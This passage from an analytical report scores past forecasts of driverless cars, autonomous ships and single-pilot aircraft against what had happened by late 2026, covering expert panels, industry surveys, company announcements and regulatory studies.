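| Freeway driving, with the driver as backup (Level 3) | 2018 | 2017–2019 | 2021, in traffic jams only |
| Freeway driving that copes with its own failures (Level 4) | 2019 | 2018–2022 | November 2025, in taxis only |
| Trucks driving in close convoy | 2020 | 2019–2022 | Daimler, a leading developer, gave up on it in 2019 |
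| Whole trips on streets and freeways, someone in the driver's seat (Level 4) | 2025 | 2024–2028 | 2025, in taxis within limited areas |
| Full automation, such as a driverless taxi | 2030 | 2025–2035 | October 2020 within a limited area; not yet everywhere |

A taxi with nobody at the wheel reached the public five months before Honda's Level 3 car. The panel had expected the opposite order, with private cars driving themselves on freeways first and driverless taxis coming last, eleven or twelve years later.

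The experts had ranked the systems by engineering difficulty, and freeway driving seemed easier because freeways have no junctions or pedestrians. But a taxi company can choose which streets to serve, map them in advance, and spread the cost of expensive sensors over many fares a day, while a car maker has to sell a car that works wherever the customer lives. Freeways also turned out to be harder than they looked, because a car that can't handle a situation can stop fairly safely on a quiet street but not in fast traffic.

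The accuracy of the taxi forecast depends on whether a limited service counts. Underwood's summary describes a taxi that "can travel to most places without a human onboard", while the survey's definition of full automation requires it to handle all the conditions a human driver does. If a limited service counts, the median forecast was ten years too late, and the service began before the earliest quartile. Otherwise, the forecast is still open, and 2030 looks too early.

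Underwood also put the questions to 217 people at a symposium on automated vehicles and 157 at a car engineers' conference. The symposium's medians were one or two years later than the panel's for the first three systems and the same for the rest. This only weakly confirms the panel's forecasts, because both audiences saw the panel's answers before giving their own. The number of panel members answering "never" fell from nine in the first round to one in the third. Underwood takes this as growing confidence, though pressure to converge would have produced the same figures.

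*Monitoring and Forecasting of Key Functions and Technologies for Automated Driving* (2022), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, collected 209 predictions from 67 publications from 2013 to 2021. The median date for market entry was 2020 for Level 3, 2025 for Level 4 and 2030 for Level 5. These dates are evenly spaced, like the Japanese panel's, which were four years apart, and probably for the same reason. The standard deviation was about eight years for Level 4 and almost sixteen for Level 5. A few sources gave dates for Level 5 as late as 2075 or 2100.

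The researchers then compared predictions made before 2020 with later ones. The median predicted date for Level 3 moved from 2020 to 2023, because 2020 had arrived and nobody could buy such a car. The medians for Levels 4 and 5 did not change. Forecasters seem to have revised only the date that had already proved wrong.

The same study, published when Waymo's taxis were already running, included a small Delphi survey that pointed to later dates. The researchers invited 81 experts, but only eleven took part and about half of those completed the second round. The experts estimated when components would be ready for mass production, and their dates for several camera technologies that the researchers linked to Level 5 were well after 2030. The researchers concluded that 2030 was too early for Level 5, perhaps by three or four years. They may well be right about the date, but their argument has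 the same weakness as the Japanese gyrocompass forecast, because engineers may find a way to do without those cameras.

In *The expected speed and impacts of vehicle automation*, Hopkins and Schwanen (2023) asked British professionals when 15 percent of new vehicles would be automated at Level 3 or above, a question only about adoption. They deliberately did not push participants towards agreement, and views stayed far apart in both optimism and certainty even after participants had seen one another's expectations. The researchers call the findings exploratory because they had trouble recruiting. The answers date from 2019 and 2020, when the project ran separate three-round surveys of professionals and the public, according to the data record *Expectations for Automated Vehicles, 2018-2023*.

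Reporting a wide spread honestly may be more useful to a decision-maker than reporting only a median of 2030. The threshold is also good because anyone with sales figures could check it. Its weakness is that it includes Level 3, so a car maker could meet it with a system that works only in traffic jams.

McKinsey's surveys are the best evidence of how industry insiders revise their forecasts, because the firm has asked them similar questions every two years. Between 2023 and 2025, most of the forecast dates moved later.

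| | 2023 survey | 2025 survey | Years ahead, 2023 | Years ahead, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 6 | 5 |
| City pilots of Level 4 in private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 7 |
| Viable driverless trucking | 2031 | 2032 | 8 | 7 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the date by which experts expected driverless taxis and trucks slipped by one year. The date for private cars slipped by two, so they came no closer, as with the Japanese traffic control system. Experts also became less likely to expect people to buy highly automated cars. In 2023, 52 percent expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or above, but in 2025 only 39 percent did. The largest group in 2025, 49 percent, expected the market to settle by 2035 on advanced driver assistance, with the person still responsible. The industry became less hopeful about private cars over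 the same two years that taxi rides multiplied.

### The Japanese dates for Levels 4 and 5

NISTEP's 2019 panel forecast that a Level 4 city service would become feasible somewhere in the world in 2025 and come into use in Japan in 2029. The first date was at least five years too late. Waymo opened its service to the public in Arizona sixteen months after the survey's second round closed. It had been testing cars there with nobody in the driver's seat since late 2017, so under NISTEP's generous definition the technology was arguably feasible before the survey began.

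The most likely explanation is that the experts were thinking of something harder than what Waymo had built, such as a service across a whole city. The unclear description of the topic probably contributed.

The panel's adoption date for Japan, 2029, cannot be checked yet. The small town of Eiheiji has had a Level 4 service since May 2023, but it consists of slow carts on a short fixed route, and few people would call that a city transport service. If a city service does open in 2029, the panel's date will be exactly right, but its forecast of a four-year lag between feasibility and adoption will be wrong, since the real lag from the first service in Arizona will be nine years. The date would be right only because the panel forecast feasibility five years too late and a lag five years too short.

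The panel gave 2030 and 2034 for Level 5. No company runs a car that can drive everywhere a person can, and California's freeway order concerned construction sites, an ordinary part of driving. The 2030 forecast will probably prove wrong, but three or four years remain.

### Companies, and a sceptic

Car makers know their own plans better than any panel does, but they also want to attract investors and engineers, which gives them a reason to announce optimistic dates. Underwood's report includes a chart of what they had announced by 2014, including "highway driving" for the Nissan Leaf in 2018 and for the Lexus LS and Tesla Model S in 2020.

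Most of these promises came true in a sense. In 2015 Tesla had a system that steers and keeps its distance on motorways, Nissan put one in the 2018 Leaf, and Lexus followed in 2021. All of them were Level 2, so the driver still had to watch the road. An announcement of "highway driving" leaves open who is responsible, and the companies delivered the easier version, in which the driver is.

The announcements of 2016 to 2019 were more specific and much less accurate. Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial taxi service in 2021, but closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors planned robotaxis in dense cities for 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, lost its California permit in October 2023 after an accident, and lost General Motors' funding a year later. BMW aimed to have highly automated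 cars in series production in 2021, but sold its first Level 3 car in 2024. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

The German study gives reason to doubt that salesmanship fully explains the optimism of the forecasts. When its researchers removed the statements of car makers and their suppliers from the 209 predictions, the medians did not change. Consultants, research institutes and government departments were, on the whole, just as optimistic as the companies. They may have been reading the same press releases, in which case their forecasts were not very independent.

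Industry bodies also produced adoption forecasts, which are the hardest to score. The *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2021) from ERTRAC, a European advisory council on road transport research, cites an estimated global market of 44 million automated vehicles by 2030. That figure is plausible if "automated" includes cars that steer themselves while the driver watches, but if it means only driverless cars, the figure is thousands of times the size of Waymo's fleet in 2026.

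Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, set out to be the opposite kind of forecaster. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, many of them in the form "no earlier than", and he has reviewed them in public every January since. For driverless taxis in the US he gave these limits:

- a service in a major city with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021
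- services in ten major cities, no earlier than 2025
- services in fifty of the hundred largest cities, no earlier than 2028
- a service in a major city that picks people up and drops them wherever they like, even within a restricted area, no earlier than 2032

The first two predictions held up, at least if the Phoenix suburbs of 2020 do not count as a major city. The third has held so far, with Waymo in about fifteen places. The fourth was much too pessimistic. By mid-2024 anyone in San Francisco could hail a Waymo at any hour and choose where to go, eight years before Brooks thought it possible. Brooks has objected in his reviews that remote staff help the cars. They do, but conventional taxi companies also have dispatchers, and one intervention every 200 miles is not remote driving.

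Unlike the companies, he therefore erred by predicting dates that were too late. He was right that the services would spread slowly from city to city, but he underestimated how well a car would soon be able to drive within one. His record also looks somewhat better than it should, because a "no earlier than" forecast is correct even if the event never happens. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so his one clear miss is more informative than his correct forecasts.

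### What the public expected

In online surveys between 2014 and 2019, Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and de Winter asked 18,970 people in 128 countries in what year most cars in their country would be able to drive fully automatically. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (2019) reports a median answer of 2030. People at a technical university who answered the same question gave 2040.

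The Michigan panel expected the first fully automated vehicle to come onto the market in 2030, whereas the public expected most cars to have that ability by then. Underwood's experts expected driverless cars to peak at 70 percent of new sales in 2045, and those sales would take many more years to replace the cars already on the road. Measured against the experts' forecast, the public was at least fifteen years too early. The simplest explanation is that respondents left out the time between a technology working and most people having it.

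Survey respondents learned from events. In the surveys of 2014 to 2016, between 15 and 22 percent expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020. By 2018, that share had fallen to between 3 and 5 percent.

### Which date the forecasters missed by more

If "feasible" means that a car somewhere can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, the panels' dates were too late, by five years in Japan and ten in Michigan. If it means that a person can buy a car that drives itself on the freeway, their dates were too early, by at least three years and, outside traffic jams, by more. If it means Level 5, the forecasts can't be scored yet. Averaging the errors across these definitions would be misleading, because the right mixture could bring the average close to zero.

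Most mistaken forecasts of adoption were too early, including company launch dates, the public's expectations and those of McKinsey's industry leaders. Brooks, whose forecasts were not too early, thought hardest of the forecasters about how slowly services spread. This conclusion is provisional because the panels' adoption dates lie between 2029 and 2045, but current numbers allow a rough check.

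Driverless cars would have to drive about 165 times as many miles as Waymo does now to account for 1 percent of miles driven in the United States. In the year to autumn 2026, Waymo's rides in California grew by about 50 percent and its miles nearly doubled. If driverless miles nationwide kept doubling every year, they would reach 1 percent in 2034. At 50 percent annual growth, they would reach it in 2039. Both rates are optimistic for such a long period because growth usually slows as a fleet gets larger, although a cheaper car or a second strong competitor could speed it up. Even at these rates, driverless cars would reach 1 percent of travel between thirteen and nineteen years after the first service began.

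## Autonomous ships: forecasts and what happened

The best-known autonomous ships steer themselves on regular commercial routes with crew still on board. The vessels that sail without anyone on board are small survey craft, which people operate from land.

| Vessels | Work | People aboard in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yara Birkeland (Norway) | Fertiliser containers over 11 nautical miles | Bridge team, with the chief engineer ashore |
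| Marit and Therese (Norway) | Goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery chain ASKO | Bridge team, with the chief engineer ashore |
| Olympia Dream Seto (Japan) | Ferry to an island, up to 500 passengers | Crew |
| Genbu and Mikage (Japan) | Containers between ports such as Kobe, Nagoya and Tokyo | Crew |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 (Japan) | Farm produce, about 1,600 km per round trip | Crew |
| Reach Remote 1 and 2 (Norway and Australia) | Seabed surveys for energy companies | Nobody |

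None of these nine vessels has reached first service in the strict sense, with nobody aboard and nobody on constant watch. The two survey vessels come closest. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 began sailing without a support ship in 2025, and its sister has completed a 26-day job off Australia, according to Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that designed them. But people on land operate both vessels. In *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts the reduction in crew at 75 percent and says that ships must become more independent before one crew can oversee several of them.

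Many smaller craft also work without crews. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, reports that more than 300 companies offer 825 designs and prototypes of automated ships, survey craft and underwater vehicles. This figure counts products, so it does not show how many craft are in use.

### Norway: one job at a time

The fertiliser maker Yara and Kongsberg announced the ship Yara Birkeland in 2017. They planned to run it with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously from 2020. It began carrying cargo in spring 2022.

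The expected date for sailing without a crew kept getting later. In 2021 Kongsberg expected the ship to be certified as autonomous in 2024, after two years of testing. In 2024 Yara expected the trial to be nearly complete by early 2026. By mid-2026 the ship still had a bridge team. Each forecast put the goal two or three years away, much as forecasts for Japan's traffic control system always put it a decade or more away.

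In March 2023 the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision, and by 2024 it could leave the quay, sail to the port of Brevik and dock while the navigator watched. The crew still moored it by hand. Yara's staff said the ship was delayed because robust technical solutions took longer to develop than they had expected and no regulations existed for such a ship.

In November 2024, Kongsberg and the shipping company Wilhelmsen launched a project to move the crew ashore one job at a time, starting with the chief engineer. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, they received approval in July 2025 to supervise one vessel from land and in October to supervise two per operator, and began a trial with three in February 2026. SINTEF reports that the next goal is to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

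The first job took fifteen months from launch to the three-ship trial. If the other two each take as long, the captain will go ashore in August 2028, eight years after the original target. That date is probably too early, because a navigator has less time than an engineer to deal with a problem.

Norway also has automated ferries. The car ferry Bastø Fosen VI crossed the Oslofjord automatically with passengers aboard in February 2020, but its crew remained on the bridge.

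### Japan: certified, with crews

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, started the MEGURI2040 programme in February 2020. Six ships made demonstration voyages between January and March 2022, and the partners then aimed to commercialise fully autonomous ships by 2025. They nearly met that date, though with crews still aboard. According to the Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026), the ferry Olympia Dream Seto passed its government inspection in December 2025, Genbu in January 2026, and Hokuren Maru No. 2 and Mikage in March 2026.

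The certificates for these ships allow less than the foundation suggests when it calls the ships equivalent to Level 4 for cars. *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), by NYK, a shipping company in the programme, describes two inspections. After the first, people must take part in every task of the navigation system. After the second, the ship may sail as an autonomous ship with only its own crew aboard, without the system's developers.

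Even after certification, a ship may make little use of its autonomous functions. The ferry's operator planned to use them fully only once its crew knew the system better, according to JST, a Japanese science agency.

The foundation originally asked for "completely unmanned" ships. The programme's director told NYK that this is technically possible, but that the partners' system is not meant to operate around the clock without human involvement. The crew can leave the bridge when conditions permit, but they stay on board to step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. With this system, the director thinks a typical coastal cargo ship could sail with three watchkeepers instead of six.

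The long-term goal has become ambiguous too. In March 2026 the foundation wanted autonomous navigation to account for 50 percent of domestic shipping by 2040. In August Nippon Foundation (2026) described the goal as making half of the coastal fleet crewless by the same year. Enough ships like the current four could meet the March goal without any of them counting toward the August one.

Neither Japan nor Norway has yet shown that autonomous ships pay for themselves. The Nippon Foundation provides more than 80 percent of the funding for MEGURI2040, whose two stages cost about 10 billion yen each. Yara says that it saves money on every container the Yara Birkeland carries, but that the investment will take a very long time to pay back.

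### The international code

The International Maritime Organization adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable:

- **1 July 2026:** the code takes effect as a voluntary instrument.
- **December 2026:** the safety committee sets up a group to plan how countries will gain experience with it.
- **2028:** work begins on a binding version.
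- **By 1 July 2030:** the organisation adopts the binding version.
- **1 January 2032:** the binding version enters into force.

In 2022 the organisation planned a voluntary code for 2024 and a binding one that would take effect at the start of 2028. The voluntary code came two years late, and the binding one is now four years behind schedule.

The code applies to cargo ships covered by the main international convention on safety at sea, which deals mostly with large ships on international voyages. It does not cover ferries, and ships on domestic routes depend mainly on national authorities. Japan's transport ministry could certify the four Japanese ships before the code existed because they sail along Japan's coast. The 2032 date therefore matters most for ocean trade. It is the date for permission, and first service could come later, or earlier if countries agree among themselves.

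The code also applies to remotely operated and autonomous ships that have a crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The captain remains responsible for the ship in every case, even when working from an office on land.

### Rolls-Royce's timetable

Rolls-Royce, then a large supplier of ship equipment, led a research project that published a timetable for autonomous ships in the white paper *Remote and Autonomous Ships* (Jokioinen, Poikonen and colleagues, 2016). *When will autonomous ships arrive?*, a 2018 forecasting study by Kooij, Colling and Benson, summarises the timetable's dates.

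| Step | Rolls-Royce's date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ships for local use | As early as 2020 | Demonstrations from 2018; cargo ships and ferries still carry crews |
| Coastal ships | 2025 | Self-steering ships with crews, from December 2025 |
| Ocean-going ships without a crew | Not before 2030 | Concept studies |
| Autonomous ocean-going ships | Not before 2035 | Concept studies |

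The forecast date for local ships seemed achievable at first. In December 2018, Rolls-Royce and the ferry operator Finferries demonstrated a car ferry, the Falco, that sailed and docked by itself in the Finnish archipelago. Regular service without a crew did not follow, and Rolls-Royce sold its commercial marine business to Kongsberg in 2019.

Rolls-Royce's head of marine innovation, Oskar Levander, also predicted in 2016 that a remote-controlled ship would be in commercial use by the end of the decade, according to Power Progress' *Autonomous Shipping Nearly Here, Report Says*. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a ship. Small crewless craft were already in service by 2017, as a study from the University of Southampton and two industry partners noted. The prediction was about five years too early if the ship must be as large as Reach Remote 1, and it has not come true yet if the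 ship must carry cargo.

The two dates for ocean-going ships are "not before" forecasts, like those of Rodney Brooks, and they look likely to prove correct. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a shipowner, a shipbuilder and two other partners agreed to study an ore carrier whose bridge could be left empty in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. It adds that much of the industry regards this as the most realistic near-term form of autonomy.

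### A forecast built from components

Kooij and colleagues found that forecasts for autonomous ships differed by decades and that none of the forecasters explained their dates. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, first forecast 2030 and then "earlier". The head of the shipping company Maersk did not expect autonomous container ships in his lifetime. The researchers converted this to "not before 2058" using his age and European life expectancy.

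Their alternative was to forecast the parts a crewless ship needs, in four steps:

1. Measure how well each technology performs now, or what it costs.
2. Fit a curve to its past performance to find its yearly rate of improvement. The curve is exponential, as in Moore's law for computer chips. The researchers accept it only if it explains at least 60 percent of the variation in the data.
3. Set the level that a crewless ship requires.
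4. Calculate when the curve reaches that level. Because rates of improvement change, repeat the calculation with a rate half as fast and a rate one and a half times as fast.

Satellite positioning illustrates the method. In 2016 GPS was accurate to 0.715 metres or better 95 percent of the time. Docking without a crew requires accuracy of 0.1 metres, according to the researchers' source, which is about seven times better. The error had been shrinking at 9.5 percent a year. At that rate, reaching 0.1 metres would take ln(7.15) / 0.095, or nearly 21 years, which gives 2037. It would take 14 years at the faster rate and 41 at the slower one, which gives the published range of 2030 to 2058.

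| Technology | Level in 2018 | Level needed | Yearly improvement | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPS, for docking | 0.715 m | 0.1 m | 9.5% | 2030–2058 |
| Satellite data, for remote control | €125,000 a month | €500 a month | 48.8% | 2026–2041 |
| Fuel cells, to replace diesel engines | €1,000 per kW | Cost of a diesel engine, then €140 | 19.2% | 2025–2060 |
| Cargo handling in automated ports | €23.60 per tonne | €2.62 per tonne | 4.6% | 2037–2101 |

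GPS was the only one of the four technologies that still fell short technically. The other three worked but cost too much, so their dates are for when they would become economically viable. The list includes fuel cells because they have few moving parts and need less attention than a diesel engine. It includes cargo handling because the crew helps to load and unload some small ships, and an owner with no crew would have to pay dockworkers instead.

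The method is easier to check than a panel's median, so its errors are easier to find. If cargo handling cost €23.60 per tonne in 2018, the same arithmetic gives a range of 2050 to 2114. The published range fits only if the calculation starts in about 2005. The cargo handling data also ended in 1990, so the forecast extends a trend last measured 28 years earlier.

The forecast depends as much on its thresholds as on its rates. Kooij and colleagues assumed that satellite data would become affordable when it cost €500 a month, which shipowners were already paying for light use. But an owner who no longer has to pay a crew could afford a much larger data bill. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds rest on anecdotal values.

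### What ships have done since

The forecast for docking has already failed. The Yara Birkeland was docking itself by 2024, six years before the earliest date in the range. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that the 135-metre Genbu docked and undocked autonomously at a pier in Tokyo in front of journalists on 27 March 2026. Crews supervised in both cases, so although these events show that ships can dock themselves, they don't show that ships can do it thousands of times without help.

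Kooij and colleagues had conceded that cameras or proximity sensors might solve the problem without better GPS. Correcting the GPS signal was a simpler solution. Their figure of 0.715 metres describes the ordinary signal anywhere in the world, but a receiver that gets corrections from a fixed station nearby can be accurate to a few centimetres. Surveyors have used these corrections since the 1990s, and it is easy to put a station in a port. The researchers had forecast only one route to docking, just as the Japanese panel had forecast only one kind of car navigation.

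Similar workarounds weakened two of the other forecasts. In 2022, SpaceX began selling its Starlink satellite service to ships for $5,000 a month, with far more capacity than a remote operator needs. That is still ten times the researchers' threshold, but a small fraction of €125,000. The Yara Birkeland runs on batteries, so it needs neither a diesel engine nor cheaper fuel cells. Batteries suit a voyage of about an hour but not an ocean crossing, so engine maintenance remains a problem for ocean-going ships.

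The method also left out mooring, which means tying the ship up and is a separate job from bringing it alongside the quay. In 2024 the job still needed people, and Yara was still testing robotic arms for it. Kooij and colleagues knew that mooring mattered, but they excluded the equipment because its market was too small to have produced any price or performance history. A method that needs decades of data will tend to overlook the parts specific to a new kind of ship, and those parts may be the ones that delay it.

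Kooij and colleagues concluded that autonomous shipping was "mostly an economic problem and not a technology problem", but their calculation left out reliability and regulation. Yara's experience only partly supports their conclusion. The components existed, but making them reliable enough to convince a regulator took years.

### What maritime experts expect

*Transport 2040*, a 2019 report by the World Maritime University, which the International Maritime Organization founded, forecast a more gradual change. It concluded that the introduction of automation in transport would be "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary". In its simulations, highly automated ships could reduce demand for seafarers by 22 percent by 2040 compared with a projection based on current technology, according to The Maritime Executive. That reduction could mean smaller crews on many ships or ships without crews in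 a few trades. The Norwegian and Japanese experience so far fits smaller crews.

World Maritime University's *Transport 2040* (2019), a companion volume on Norway, considers five conditions besides technical feasibility: a sound business model, regulation, public acceptance, the labour market and the skills of users. It argues that an autonomous ship is a new class of vessel that does not compete with the existing fleet. If so, the slow replacement of old ships would matter less for the first services than for wide adoption.

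World Maritime University's second *Transport 2040* report (2023) drew on a survey of 112 experts and three workshops with 50 in late 2021 and early 2022. The experts rated how probable each technology was, and the researchers sorted the results into three periods: 2022–2026, 2027–2030 and 2031–2040. The report lists the growing importance of autonomous ships among the ten trends most likely to affect shipping. The periods are easier to defend than single years, but the last is so long that a technology expected in 2031 could arrive in 2040 and still fit the forecast.

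The transport workers' federation that represents seafarers' unions paid for both studies. The university says the federation did not interfere. The studies' broad conclusion that people will still be needed matches what has happened so far.

Industry opinion has also become more cautious. Roland Berger's *Autonomous shipping industry survey 2025* (2025) questioned just over 20 people at a marine equipment fair in Amsterdam and found that the market was developing more slowly than earlier projected. Asked what autonomous shipping meant, 41 percent chose remote control, 29 percent partial remote control and 29 percent full autonomy. Asked about obstacles, 28 percent chose connected infrastructure and 26 percent regulation.

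The same people estimated what share of commercial shipping autonomous vessels would have.

| Expected share | In 2035 | In 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5% | 40% of respondents | 14% |
| 5 to 10% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 to 20% | 13% | 29% |
| Up to half | 7% | 21% |

The median answer is a market share of 5 to 10 percent in 2035 and about 10 percent in 2040. The reported percentages suggest that only about fifteen people answered, so the 7 percent who expect up to half of the market by 2035 are probably one person. Most respondents had some form of remote control in mind.

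### Scoring the Japanese dates

For uncrewed, self-navigating merchant ships, NISTEP's 2019 panel gave 2027 for feasibility and 2031 for use in Japan.

Japan's demonstration voyages of early 2022 arguably met NISTEP's generous definition of feasibility, so the experts' first date, 2027, was about five years too late, as it was for driverless taxis. If feasibility means that a merchant ship can do its whole job with nobody aboard, 2027 could still prove right but is probably too early. The Norwegian ships are among the best candidates, and they still have a navigator aboard.

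The 2031 date is harder to meet. Japan has had self-navigating ships in commercial use since December 2025, more than five years ahead of the forecast, but the topic specified uncrewed ships. The transport ministry is aiming for "full-fledged commercial navigation by around 2030", and the system it has certified keeps people on board. The international timetable need not delay an uncrewed service, because a coastal route falls under Japanese law. A single short trip in commercial service with nobody on board might be enough for an auditor to count the forecast as met, but nobody in the programme has announced one.

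## Pilotless aircraft: forecasts and what happened

Aviation has the longest gap of the three transport sectors between a working system and its ordinary use. Automatic landing on airliners is the clearest example. Automation has gone further in small aircraft. Drones deliver parcels in several countries, and in 2025 China licensed two companies to fly paying passengers with no pilot on board.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

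In September 1947 a US Air Force transport flew from Newfoundland to England without anyone touching the controls, even during take-off and landing. A crew rode along in case something went wrong, as crews still do.

Airlines adopted automatic landing in stages. Britain's Air Registration Board approved the Trident's Autoflare system on 3 June 1965, a week before its first landing with passengers, according to *Ear-to-ground*. Five months later the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that a completely automatic system needed more research before it could be certified, and that the airline flying the Trident used its equipment only within certain limits of visibility (Hansard, 1965).

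Computers now do most of the flying. *Jerome Bouchard and Nicolas Baggioni on Single Pilot Commercial Flights* (2017) estimates that airline pilots sometimes fly by hand for as little as three to five minutes per flight. Bouchard and Baggioni, consultants at Oliver Wyman, wrote that cockpits in the 1960s had five people: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s only the two pilots were left.

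Airliner cockpit crews shrank unevenly. *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, lists a crew of four for the de Havilland Comet in 1952 and three for the Boeing 747-300 in 1983. But the short-haul Douglas DC-9 had flown with two pilots since 1965. The 747 kept its flight engineer until a new version arrived in 1989, 24 years after the DC-9. American pilots' unions opposed two-pilot crews until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots were enough.

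This history, which supporters of a single pilot often cite, is a poor guide to the next step. Better equipment took over the specialised work of radio operators, navigators and flight engineers, but two people who could fly the aircraft always remained, and going from two pilots to one removes that backup.

### Forecasts of the single-pilot airliner

In October 2017 Bouchard and Baggioni forecast that passengers might see single-pilot planes within three to five years. They called the change inevitable because airlines want lower costs, but added that it depended on certification. They thought that the technology for pilotless airliners already existed but that passengers' distrust would keep it out of use.

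According to ATI, the aircraft maker Embraer was looking to provide single-pilot capability between 2020 and 2025. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) gives later dates and also reports the dates in ATI's technology roadmap.

| Forecaster | What would happen | Forecast date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchard and Baggioni | Single-pilot passenger planes | 2020–2022 | Did not happen |
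| Embraer | Single-pilot capability | 2020–2025 | No such airliner in service |
| ATI | Single-pilot cargo aircraft, then airliners | End of the 2020s, then about 2035 | Open |
| Harris | Single-pilot cargo flights, then passenger flights | Early 2030s, then later that decade | Open |

Embraer's forecast is hard to score because "capability" could mean that one person can fly the aircraft while the law still requires two. Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific pursued an easier goal, having one pilot at the controls during the cruise. They were reportedly aiming for 2025 but missed that date too.

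In 2017 the single-pilot airliner was forecast to be about four years away, and in 2023 it was forecast to be more than ten years away. Different forecasters made these predictions, so the shift does not show one group changing its mind. The shift is larger than the one in forecasts for driverless taxis.

The cost argument for single-pilot aircraft is also weaker than it sounds. Harris cites estimates that removing one pilot would cut the cost of a flight by 2 to 4 percent. Another estimate, based on the Boeing 737-300, puts the saving at $50,000 to $175,000 per aircraft per year, or $1.25 million to $4.38 million over 25 years. Single-pilot aircraft would also need more support staff on the ground, and Harris points out that the saving disappears unless fewer than one ground worker is added for each co-pilot removed. The case is strongest for small regional aircraft, where pilots' pay is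 a larger share of the total cost.

### Why the European study could not show equal safety

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) explains the conclusion of a study of reduced crews that EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace researchers. The researchers examined long-haul flights on which one pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. They interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two flight simulators.

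They concluded that nobody had found a good enough replacement for the second pilot in several situations. The first was a pilot falling ill. A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors are not yet as reliable as a colleague, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a pilot may not need to touch the controls for a long time during cruise.

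A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot at the controls chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

Waking the second pilot does not solve the problem at once, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure in the experiments barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to follow. The sleep experiment found no effect of grogginess on crew performance, but it had few participants. The worst case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, when the sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

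Toilet breaks are another problem. The lone pilot must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, which is shorter than the longest time a pilot would spend alone. The researchers would have to count a pilot who could not wait as incapacitated, and the only replacement would be a half-awake colleague.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for flights with one pilot in the cruise, which is not the same as finding such flights less safe. Manufacturers had not given them details of their planned systems, so a better cockpit could change the result. But manufacturers have to prove that their aircraft are safe, and these flights won't be approved until they do. The consultants of 2017 mentioned certification as a condition of their forecast, and it turned out to be the deciding factor.

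The study also weakened the economic case. The researchers expected no savings because they assumed that regulators would keep today's limits on pilots' flying time. Airlines would gain only if the same two pilots could fly for longer.

EASA has since turned to new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and would reconsider smaller crews only after gathering data on the technology's benefits in those flights. The agency described single-pilot airline flights as "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that anyone could ever manage the risks. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for artificial intelligence in aviation.

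### One pilot for the whole flight

In a companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) considered flights with a single pilot from take-off to landing. If the pilot collapsed near the ground, a system would have to detect it almost instantly and take over. They conclude that the aircraft would in practice have to be capable of autonomous flight. A single-pilot airliner would therefore need most of the technology of a pilotless one, and forecasters who treat it as an easy halfway step have probably expected it too early.

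The alternative is a second pilot on the ground. The researchers did not consider one ground pilot per flight realistic, and it would save nothing. One ground pilot for several flights could save money, but it would require a secure and reliable radio link and a pilot who can go from boredom to handling an emergency in seconds.

Accident records show the value of a second pilot. In American charter and similar flights from 1980 to 1989, investigators recorded 32 pilot incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations in the same decade, and each time the other pilot landed safely. These figures are old, and the comparison is weaker now that some small aircraft can land themselves when a passenger presses a button. That equipment has yet to be proved in aircraft carrying hundreds of people.

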